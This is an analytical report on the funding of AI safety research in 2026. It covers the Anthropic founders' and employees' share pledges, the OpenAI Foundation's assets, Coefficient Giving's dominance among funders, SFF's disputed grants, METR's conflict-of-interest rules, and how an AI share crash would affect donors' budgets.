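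A profit-funded lab needs a large business behind it, and its budget is much less stable than that business. A consultancy that keeps 15% of its revenue as profit before research would need about $33 million in revenue to fund the hypothetical ten-person lab that costs $5 million a year, with nothing left for the owner or for a bad year. If revenue then fell by a fifth and other costs stayed the same, the firm would lose nearly $2 million before paying any researchers.

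A software consultancy that funds research from its own income can normally count researchers' wages as a business expense, which keeps the tax treatment simple, and it doesn't need a foundation or an exit. Its main advantage is speed, since the person who earns the money can decide immediately to spend it on an experiment. But the owner can also move the researchers to client work whenever orders are strong or cash is short, and outsiders may never hear about it. Software consultancy is also one of the trades that AI coding agents are most likely to undercut. For these reasons, the model seems better suited to small, unusual projects than to a large institute.

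### Shares in AI companies

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged when they founded the company to give away 80% of their shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeated the promise in a January 2026 essay in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and the company repeated it when it filed to list on the stock market in October.

The value of this pledge has moved quickly. The founders held about 1.69 billion shares. At the price in Anthropic's last private funding round, 80% of them were worth $79.4 billion, as Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which raises the figure to

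1.69 billion × 0.80 × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

Nobody had given or promised anything more in the meantime. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion.

The founders' pledge isn't legally binding. Anthropic's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. Sataua notes that the founders could give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles. They could also give away nearly all their shares without losing their say in how the company is run.

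Employees are a separate source. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff pledge shares to charity through a company matching programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and drawn about $53 billion in matches, at a share price of $95. The table converts both amounts to the listing price.

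| Source of shares | Number of shares | Value at $83 | Status | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112bn | Revocable pledge | Mostly by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20bn | Pledge | From spring 2027 |
| Company match | About 560 million | $46bn | Promised by the company | From spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70bn | Set aside by the company | When the company chooses |

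Anthropic says that these promises together cover roughly 20% of its shares, in a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The rows above add up to about 18%, which is close enough given how rough the employee estimates are. The 20% includes both personal promises and shares the company has set aside, and almost none of it is money that a charity has received. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that because all of it is stock, a fall in the share price would shrink every row at once.

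The employee programme may matter more to safety research than its size suggests. It has thousands of donors, many of whom know the technical work well, and no single donor could force a laboratory to close by withdrawing support. If all the employee pledges came from current participants, they would average about $7.6 million per person before the match, enough to start a small organisation.

### From pledge to laboratory

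Consider an early Anthropic employee with 20,000 vested shares. Vesting is the process by which staff earn the right to keep their shares, commonly over about four years. Someone who leaves early normally loses the part that has not vested, and a charity that hoped for those shares loses them too. This employee pledges half of her vested shares, or 10,000, and the company adds 30,000 under its three-for-one match. At $83 a share, charities can expect

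40,000 × $83 = $3.32 million.

The money isn't available yet. After a listing, existing shareholders usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, because many sales at once could sharply lower the price. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Other investors can sell sooner. Faisal reports that up to 303 million shares become eligible for sale on 15 December 2026, and up to 303 million more on 5 January 2027. If such sales and bad news cut the price by 40% before spring, the employee's gift would shrink to about $2 million, even though she had kept her promise in full.

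The founders face the longest lock-up, which lasts up to 365 days from 18 November, or ends earlier if the company has reported its results for the third quarter of 2027. But each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for roughly $280 million, so together they received nearly $2 billion before tax. They sold only about 1.4% of their holdings, but the proceeds are around twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The founders could therefore become major funders before the lock-up ends.

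When the lock-up ends, the employee has to choose who receives the shares. US donors usually give shares directly instead of selling them first. If the employee has held the shares for more than a year, she can generally deduct their full market value from her taxable income, up to a limit, and neither she nor the charity pays tax on the rise in price. The company's matching shares are non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them like any others.

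She could give the shares directly to a research organisation, which would have to sell them and then budget for a large gift that might not be repeated. A very rich donor might set up a private foundation, which needs staff and must by law pay out about 5% of its assets each year. Most employees will probably find it easier to use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that accepts the shares, sells them and later makes grants on the donor's advice. Anthropic works with companies that run such accounts, including Daffy.

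Donor-advised funds can cause the longest delay. The donor gets her tax deduction when the shares go in, but the law sets no deadline for her to recommend a grant. Fortune (2026) says she can put off deciding where to give for "12 months, 12 years, or never". American accounts of this kind hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it in a typical year. That is well above the 5% that private foundations must spend, but the average can include many accounts that pay out nothing. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier donors because they see the effects of the technology every day. He has an interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible for people who believe that the next few years are decisive.

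The founders can withdraw their pledges altogether until they transfer the money to a fund or foundation. After that, the money must go to charity, but the donor can still choose another cause. An employee who cared mostly about AI safety in 2024 might prefer by 2027 to fund malaria nets, or a programme for workers who have lost their jobs to AI.

Suppose the employee's account pays out a quarter of its money in the first year and she gives a tenth of that to safety research. The field gets $83,000, which would pay for one researcher for two months at the hypothetical lab, where each costs $500,000 a year with overheads. If she sent the whole $3.32 million to the lab at once, it would fund the entire lab for eight months. Her choices about how much to pay out and how much of that to give to safety reduce the lab's budget as much as a 97.5% fall in the share price would.

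Even an approved grant can fall through. In October 2026, SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing it, because it objected to public statements the researcher had made. By then the researcher had received a Speculation Grant.

### The company's own fund

The Public Benefit Fund has a different legal basis from the personal pledges. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

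The effect of that formula depends on whether the steps compound. If each step equals half of the original baseline, a company that doubles in value passes two steps, and the board could raise the fund to 9%. If each step is 50% above the last, the company has to reach 2.25 times its baseline for the same increase. In either case, the board can decide to add nothing.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. An ordinary American charity must keep its assets for charitable purposes permanently, and it faces limits on what it may fund. An LLC can make grants, invest in companies or send money directly to people. Anthropic says it chose an LLC for this flexibility, and has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But Anthropic still controls the shares. It has committed them but not yet given them away, so no laboratory can count on them.

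Independent safety researchers may see little of this money. Anthropic says that its safety and interpretability research has commercial as well as public value and therefore belongs inside the company. Its example of a use for the fund is AI's effect on jobs, and it also mentions possible large donations to non-profits or payments to particular groups of people. None of the company's other recent commitments is mainly for research on preventing catastrophes. According to Faisal, they are $200 million to study AI and the labour market, $150 million for fellowships that place people at non-profits to help those organisations use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

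### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation became wealthy all at once, when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The charity had about $14 million at the start of that year. By 31 December it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total of $167 billion made it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

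The OpenAI Foundation's grants to community organisations in 2025 came to 0.02% of its year-end assets. That comparison is harsh, because the foundation had owned the shares for only two months. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report of 4 December, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The commitments equal about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. As a public charity, the foundation is exempt from the 5% rule for private foundations, which would require it to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

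A shortage of people may explain some of this slowness. Manifund could find only three named staff on the foundation's AI resilience team, and the foundation was advertising 15 jobs in November. It has been hiring from other funders. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme joined in July, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. The person who now leads the foundation's work on preventing and treating disease came from Coefficient Giving. By hiring other funders' staff, a rich new funder can slow their work for a while, even as it adds to the total money available.

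The foundation's assets are also hard to price. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation, its 26% stake was worth about $220 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives about $130 billion for the same stake in October, which implies a company value of $500 billion. The $90 billion difference comes entirely from the choice of valuation.

### How much could reach safety research?

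A rough estimate for the Anthropic founders needs only three numbers: the value of the pledge, the share they give away each year, and the share of those gifts that goes to AI safety.

$112 billion × yearly giving rate × safety share = yearly money for safety

The table shows the result for some possible values.

| Given away each year | 10% to AI safety | 25% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $112 million | $280 million |
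| 5% | $560 million | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | $1.12 billion | $2.8 billion |

These are illustrations, since no founder has announced a yearly rate of giving or the fraction that would go to safety. They assume that the share price stays at $83 and apply only to the first year. A donor who gives away 10% of the remaining shares every year will have given away half the original shares in under seven years.

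The giving rate makes the most difference, and people who have studied it disagree widely. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, assumes a fast rate of 10% a year. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimates that there will be about $370 billion in new charitable assets, from sources that include the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledge and the employee programme. At 10% a year, that would produce $37 billion annually for all causes. Pollard reports the figure as a minimum, and a newspaper column reprinted by DT Next says Ransohoff suggested that the eventual total could be as high as $100 billion.

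In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says that $40 billion a year would equal the spending of four or five Gates Foundations but less than a tenth of all American giving. Ransohoff's estimate of the assets now looks low, because it included about $150 billion beyond the OpenAI stake, while the Anthropic founders' and employees' pledges, with the match, come to about $178 billion at the listing price.

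The 10% rate is more doubtful. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year, even when public campaigns urged them to give more. At that rate, $370 billion would produce between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year. Ransohoff applies her rate to money already promised to charity, while the historical rate covers private fortunes in general. People who have made a promise will probably give faster. But the founders' shares are still private property, so they could plausibly give at the lower rate. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to feel more urgency than their predecessors, because many of them think the technology is both dangerous and promising.

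There is less evidence about the share that will go to safety, but existing funders offer a rough guide. About a third of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025 was for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund's estimate of the OpenAI Foundation's safety giving in 2026 equals a quarter of the $1 billion in grants that the foundation aims to approve in a year. The 25% column in the table therefore represents donors who give roughly the same share to safety as the institutions that already care most about it. Individual donors could easily give less.

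Many of them seem to share Coefficient's interests, which include global health and farm animals as well as AI. Several of Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the causes where a donation does the most good. In 2010, Amodei wrote about his charitable donations on GiveWell's blog and weighed how bad an adult's death is compared with an infant's. Charities that fight poverty or improve the lives of wild animals are preparing for new gifts, and the leader of one animal charity told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Ransohoff expects the new money to concentrate on the "AI transition", a phrase that can include jobs, education and public services as well as preventing catastrophes.

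Politics may also affect the choice. Critics close to the Trump White House have attacked effective altruism and mocked Amodei's old blog post. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that an Anthropic co-founder would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. He didn't name the donor or the amount, and it isn't clear whether the gift will count towards the 80%. It would be among the first visible donations from this new wealth, and it wouldn't fund AI safety.

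Berger said that Coefficient, which many of these donors are likely to consult, had "basically no idea" how much they would bring, because they are a collection of individuals. Their first large funding decisions should become visible after spring 2027, when employees can move their shares. Even then, much of the money may go into donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose which donor recommended which grant.

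## How independent is research paid for by founders' wealth?

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that guardrails for AI are "a really natural role for philanthropy to play", because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. To fill that role, philanthropy has to fund researchers who can publish bad news about an AI company or study a question that doesn't interest their main donor. But one couple supplies more than half of the money, several large donors have owned shares in Anthropic, and a fall in AI share prices could cut many budgets at once.

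### One couple's share of the money

In 2025 Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72% of the roughly $566 million in Manifund's list of funders. For 2026, Coefficient's estimated $1 billion is 54% of an estimated total of about $1.85 billion. The list leaves out AI companies' own research budgets and most government spending.

The real drop may be smaller, because about $650 million of the 2026 total consists of targets, upper limits and estimates for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. If those four give half as much as expected, Coefficient's share will be about 65%. Outside Coefficient, Dustin Moskovitz put $29 million into SFF's 2026 main round and planned about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's AI money comes from him and Cari Tuna, the couple's share of the unadjusted 2026 total is 56%.

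In 2024 Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, dropped several small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and decided not to enter new ones for the time being. Staff at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had wanted to explore research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. Its leaders had limited time and wanted to concentrate on work they felt sure about. Even a small grant, if controversial, can also take up a donor's attention and hurt their reputation. After that, Open Philanthropy's staff needed a stronger case before recommending any grant that would take up much of the couple's attention.

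By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider funding work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Before that, researchers studying digital minds could not get money from the field's largest funder for more than a year, although nobody had shown that their work was bad.

Other donors can limit this kind of damage. Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, and Longview set up a private fund for digital minds. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so groups that want to restrict AI have somewhere else to apply. But SFF's 2026 main round was about 6% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. A group that only Tallinn likes can survive, but it probably can't grow as fast as Redwood Research has.

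A dominant funder also has some advantages. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI teams, while Longview has ten. They can compare projects across the whole field and make a $160 million commitment that a dozen smaller donors would struggle to arrange.

Coefficient has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that new donors can do this only if they don't leave their decisions to Coefficient. The March 2026 article also discloses that Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI, so reporting on this problem also relies partly on the same money.

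### SFF's disputed grants

One enthusiastic SFF evaluator can get an unusual project recommended, but the donors and the company that runs the process can still refuse to go ahead. Both refused in 2026, the first year Tallinn shared a round with another funder.

The round had twelve evaluators and three tracks. SFF had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in the "Freedom" track but ended up recommending $31.2 million, almost half of the round's total. Survival and Flourishing Corp left some recommended applications unprocessed. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

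Most donors would accept the rule about violence, which is narrow, but the rule about discourse could cover much more, including an angry but peaceful campaign against an AI company. Manifund's account of the dispute doesn't identify the blocked applications, so it's hard to judge how broadly the company applied either rule.

The company also asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It has named four: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Its earlier messages wrongly said this panel could approve or veto grants, but the company now says the opinions are not binding. Even so, FAR.AI received an SFF recommendation in 2025, so at least one panel member has competed for the same money as the groups it assesses.

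In October, SFF publicly withdrew its funding for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, except for the Speculation Grant he had already received. It called his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

SFF's explanation concerned Wentworth's public statements and did not criticise his research. Private donors are entitled to choose their associates, and few people would want a rule forcing them to pay someone whose views they found repellent. The harm to research depends on how many other donors the person can approach. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also the two largest named funders of Lightcone Commons, so a researcher who loses their support at SFF may lose it there too.

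### Do Anthropic shares compromise METR?

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) called for a congressional investigation into its ties with Anthropic, claiming that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He said that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. According to Bass, the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio, and the foundation is the "overwhelming funder" of the organisations around METR. He argued that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic.

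The size of the stake is plausible. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also says that Moskovitz transferred shares reportedly worth about $500 million in 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at nearly $1 trillion in its last private funding round, roughly a sixteenfold increase. A $500 million stake growing at the same rate would be worth about $8 billion, or slightly less after the company issued new shares.

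It is less clear who owns the shares. The Examiner says only that they went to Moskovitz's charity, and the Associated Press reports that the couple have not named the non-profit that holds them. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan as directors and shows $5.9 billion in assets. A year later the assets were $7.94 billion, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax data. Both filings predate the transfer, so they can't be used to confirm Bass's account. If the foundation received the shares and its other assets have not changed since June 2024, a $7.7 billion stake would be 49% of the total, so "most of the portfolio" is possible but unproven.

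Bass's argument is weakest on METR's own income. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient is among them. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious charitable work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the project raised about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI abilities.

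The list of supporters gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so METR could have received some money from Good Ventures. The list also includes SFF, whose funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were both early investors in Anthropic. METR therefore has indirect links to people who have owned Anthropic shares, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the company pays it.

METR discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and a large amount of free use, but says it has never accepted money from them. This free access may threaten METR's independence more than Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic do. A company that disliked METR's findings could cut off its access in a day, while a fall in Anthropic's share price would take months or years to affect donations to METR.

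### A financial link is not a biased result

Bass's post traces money and careers but doesn't identify a distorted finding. To show that METR's findings were biased, a critic would need evidence, for example, that METR judged Anthropic's models more gently than OpenAI's on the same tests or held back a result that embarrassed Anthropic, or that other researchers repeated its measurements and found more danger.

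The financial incentive is also fairly small for any one organisation. Suppose a harsh METR report cut Anthropic's share price by 5%. A $7.7 billion stake would lose $385 million. If its owner pays out 5% a year, annual grants would fall by about $19 million, and if a third of those grants went to AI safety, the whole field would lose about $6 million a year. METR would lose at most a fraction of that. The donor has much more at stake than the evaluator, although the couple made their transfer to avoid profiting personally.

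A donor's shares are more likely to affect who gets funded than what a funded researcher writes. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might instead think that campaigning for a pause is a poor use of money, and would then refuse even if nobody connected with it owned Anthropic shares. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, so a conflict of interest damages trust even when the donor is honest.

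The donor may not be able to tell them apart either. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the researcher Carlsmith accepts that owning a company's shares can make a person less willing to push for things that would hurt its business. He thinks other AI-linked investments have a similar but less direct effect, and says he owns some. His answer is to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. This is sensible for one person, but outsiders can't check whether it works.

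Personal ties can also link funders to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In February 2026 he led a revision of Anthropic's safety policy. The new version recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and says these bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits best placed to do such reviews. Those donations could make the non-profits look less independent.

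METR has responded by tightening its rules. In 2025 its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026, Transformer described a rule against money from AI companies, their executives and the people METR works with on major risk decisions, and METR said its practice was usually stricter. It now refuses all gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. This makes hiring harder, because METR competes with those companies for staff, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited how many people it could hire.

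Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer's article appeared, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

Many people who monitor Anthropic have similar beliefs to those who work there, and rules about gifts can't change that. The same people also often hold roles at several organisations in the field. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR. She also sits on the advisory board of a Schmidt Sciences programme on trustworthy AI, and Schmidt Sciences supports METR. Such overlaps are normal in a small field and don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, but they mean that researchers could share a blind spot even if every donor sold their AI shares.

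Donors face similar complaints about their influence on government. The Washington Examiner's article criticises the role of technology donors in AI policy under President Biden. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor discussed in the article, replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules when he took leave to work at the White House. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts. His reply addresses rule-breaking but doesn't settle whether a few donors have too much say over which experts governments hear from.

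The OpenAI Foundation has a much closer link to an AI company than Good Ventures does. It owns 26% of OpenAI and, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, has formal authority over the company as its non-profit parent. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition that wants these charitable assets to serve the public. If the foundation funds a team to test OpenAI's models, the team will depend on a donor that helps govern the company and gets most of its wealth from it. The foundation could reduce the problem by letting an outside panel choose the grantees and promising not to review their results before publication.

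### Giving the shares away

In October 2026, Coefficient adopted a policy to prevent future conflicts of this kind. It increasingly invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will now immediately give the foundation any shares it receives. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies they support.

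Suppose Coefficient invests $10 million in a start-up that sells security tools to AI companies and receives 10% of its shares. Coefficient gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. If another company later buys the start-up for $300 million, the charity gets about $30 million, assuming its stake hasn't been diluted, and Coefficient gets nothing. Coefficient could therefore fund research on a law requiring such tools and would not profit if the law passed. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

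The policy doesn't cover shares from earlier investments. As worded, it allows the couple's non-profit to keep the Anthropic shares that caused the METR dispute. It also doesn't cover any shares Moskovitz and Tuna still own in Facebook, now Meta, which builds large AI models. The words "by default" allow exceptions too.

A subtler problem is that Coefficient already funds the malaria charity. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212 million grant to it in August, with money from Good Ventures. If the charity later received $30 million from the sale of a start-up, Coefficient could still gain from the sale by giving the charity $30 million less and spending the difference on something else. This may not happen, since the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years and would still need Coefficient's grants. Coefficient could rule this out by promising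 to ignore the donated shares when it decides how much to give.

Astralis instead restricts who can donate to it, refusing money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. It also says no single donor dominates its pooled fund. Non-profits it supports, such as METR, can therefore accept its grants without indirectly taking money from an Anthropic employee.

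Astralis's ban on employees' money, as Manifund describes it, doesn't cover investors. An early Anthropic investor who never worked there can still donate, despite having the same financial interest as an engineer with the same number of shares. The ban will also exclude more money over time. Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $66 billion at the listing price, and Astralis can take none of it from current staff. Organisations with strict rules may end up much smaller than those without them, even if their research is better.

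### The collapse of FTX

The worst loss of funding so far involved a cryptocurrency fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, gave part of his wealth through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to grants and investments in AI safety, biosecurity and other causes, but many recipients were still waiting for their money in November.

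FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange couldn't pay because it had passed their money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Organisations that had hired people in expectation of those grants had to find the money for salaries elsewhere.

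Grantees that had already received money from FTX also risked having to repay it, even if they had already spent it. When a company goes bankrupt, US law lets its administrators recover some gifts it made while insolvent, because it got nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several charities in the effective altruism movement, later agreed to return $26.8 million, everything that FTX and its foundation had given it in 2022.

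Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to replace FTX, but technology shares had fallen sharply in 2022 and FTX's collapse left many more projects in need of support. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and related work while it reconsidered its standards, and invited applications from grantees that had lost their FTX money.

The Good Ventures Foundation's tax data suggest that the rescue didn't come from a large rise in overall spending. The foundation made charitable payments of $344 million in the year to June 2022, $338 million the next year and $377 million the year after, according to ProPublica. It supports many causes and isn't the couple's only way of giving, so these figures don't measure AI safety grants. But with the total roughly flat, more money for stranded projects probably meant less for others.

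A fall in Anthropic's share price would do a different kind of damage. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A charity that sold its donated shares before a crash could therefore keep the cash, but one still waiting for a pledge would be no better off than the Future Fund's unpaid grantees.

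### If AI shares fell by 80%

TNW calls outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The description is too strong for much of today's money, which came from Facebook shares, but it will fit better as wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI arrives. It may already fit Good Ventures fairly well if Bass is right about how large its stake is and where it is held.

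Consider a hypothetical foundation with $16 billion, half of it in AI shares. It gives away 5% of its assets each year and spends a quarter of that on AI safety:

$16 billion × 0.05 × 0.25 = $200 million.

If AI shares fall by 80%, the foundation's $8 billion stake shrinks to $1.6 billion. Its other investments may lose value too, because many large companies now depend on AI spending. The table compares this foundation with two others that start with the same total and policy.

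| Foundation's assets | Safety budget before the crash | AI shares fall 80%, other assets hold steady | AI shares fall 80%, other assets fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI shares | $200m | $200m | $140m |
| Half in AI shares | $200m | $120m | $90m |
| Only AI shares | $200m | $40m | $40m |

Funding for new projects would fall by a larger percentage than these totals, because foundations try to keep their existing promises. If the half-and-half foundation has already committed $100 million of next year's money to multi-year grants, it normally has another $100 million for new ones. If its budget falls by 40% to $120 million, it has only $20 million for new grants, 80% less than usual. With $90 million, it can't pay for what it has already promised. Established organisations would lose little at first, but people starting organisations or trying to enter the field would find almost no funding.

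The foundation can offset some of the loss by spending its assets faster. To keep its safety budget at $200 million after its assets fall to $7.2 billion, it would need to give away about 11% of them a year, or spend a larger share of its giving on safety. Good Ventures has had high payout rates before, with payments equal to 8.6% of its year-end assets in the year to June 2022, compared with 4.8% two years later. A donor who believes the next few years are decisive might be willing to spend 11% a year, but each further year of low asset prices would leave less to spend.

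When one large donor failed in 2022, another was still able to help. An AI crash could make the Anthropic founders, their employees, the OpenAI Foundation and some older donors poorer at the same time. AI companies might also cut their own safety teams, and venture investors would become more cautious. The most secure organisations would be those with cash reserves and support from governments or from older foundations such as Packard and Pew, whose founders made their fortunes in other industries.

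Donors could also prepare by selling some AI shares early and holding bonds instead, but lock-ups prevent Anthropic's staff and founders from selling most of theirs until 2027. Some donors would rather keep their shares anyway, as a form of insurance. They reason that fast AI progress makes safety research more urgent and AI shares more valuable, so they would have more money when it is most useful. They expect the shares to fall if progress stalls, but the world would then have more time and need less safety research each year.

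The argument works if share prices fall because AI stops improving. But prices can fall for many other reasons. Cheap models that anyone can download could destroy the leading companies' profits while spreading dangerous abilities more widely. Higher interest rates could reduce the value of every fast-growing company without slowing research much. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the number of people using the internet kept growing.

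A serious accident caused by an AI system would be worse still. Investors might sell AI shares within hours, and governments would want outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. Evaluators would have more work than ever, just as the donors who pay them lost much of their money. Even a real pause in AI progress could do lasting harm if it ended after three years, because many researchers would have taken other jobs by then.

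## How large is the gap between safety funding and commercial AI investment?

Funders outside the AI companies expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. In the same year, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Dividing the middle of that range by the safety figure gives

$730 billion ÷ $1.85 billion ≈ 395,

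or a ratio of about 1 to 395. Other people publish ratios several times higher or lower, mainly because they count different things on each side. The funding gap in this section is the difference between safety funding and commercial AI investment. Whether good projects go without money is a separate question.

### Adding up the grants

The safety figure comes from the 13 funders in Manifund's list. In millions of dollars, their expected giving in 2026 is

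1,000 + 250 + 200 + 100 + 100 + 64 + 45 + 40 + 20 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 1,852.

Only eight of them have a significant figure for 2025:

409 + 60 + 35 + 30 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 1 = 566.

On these numbers, giving has more than tripled in a year. Both sums have faults, but some matter much more than others.

Double counting inflates the total only slightly. BlueDot's $11 million comes partly from Coefficient Giving, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund passed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons. Removing all three amounts lowers the total by about $16 million. If Coefficient's $1 billion also includes the roughly $34 million that Dustin Moskovitz gave or planned to give through SFF and Lightcone Commons, the overlap rises to $50 million, still under 3% of the total.

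The missing 2025 entries don't change the gap much either. Astralis has no figure for 2025, but it raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or roughly $20 million a year. Manifund also leaves some funders out of both sums. The Future of Life Institute lists $7 million in grants for 2025, and in September 2026 Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, promised $5 million for safety research.

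Biosecurity is harder to separate. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion probably excludes it. Coefficient applies that figure to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and reports biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for "catastrophic risks", a phrase that normally includes engineered pandemics, but Coefficient should know better what its own figure covers. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, however, is an estimate for a programme that includes biological and cyber defence.

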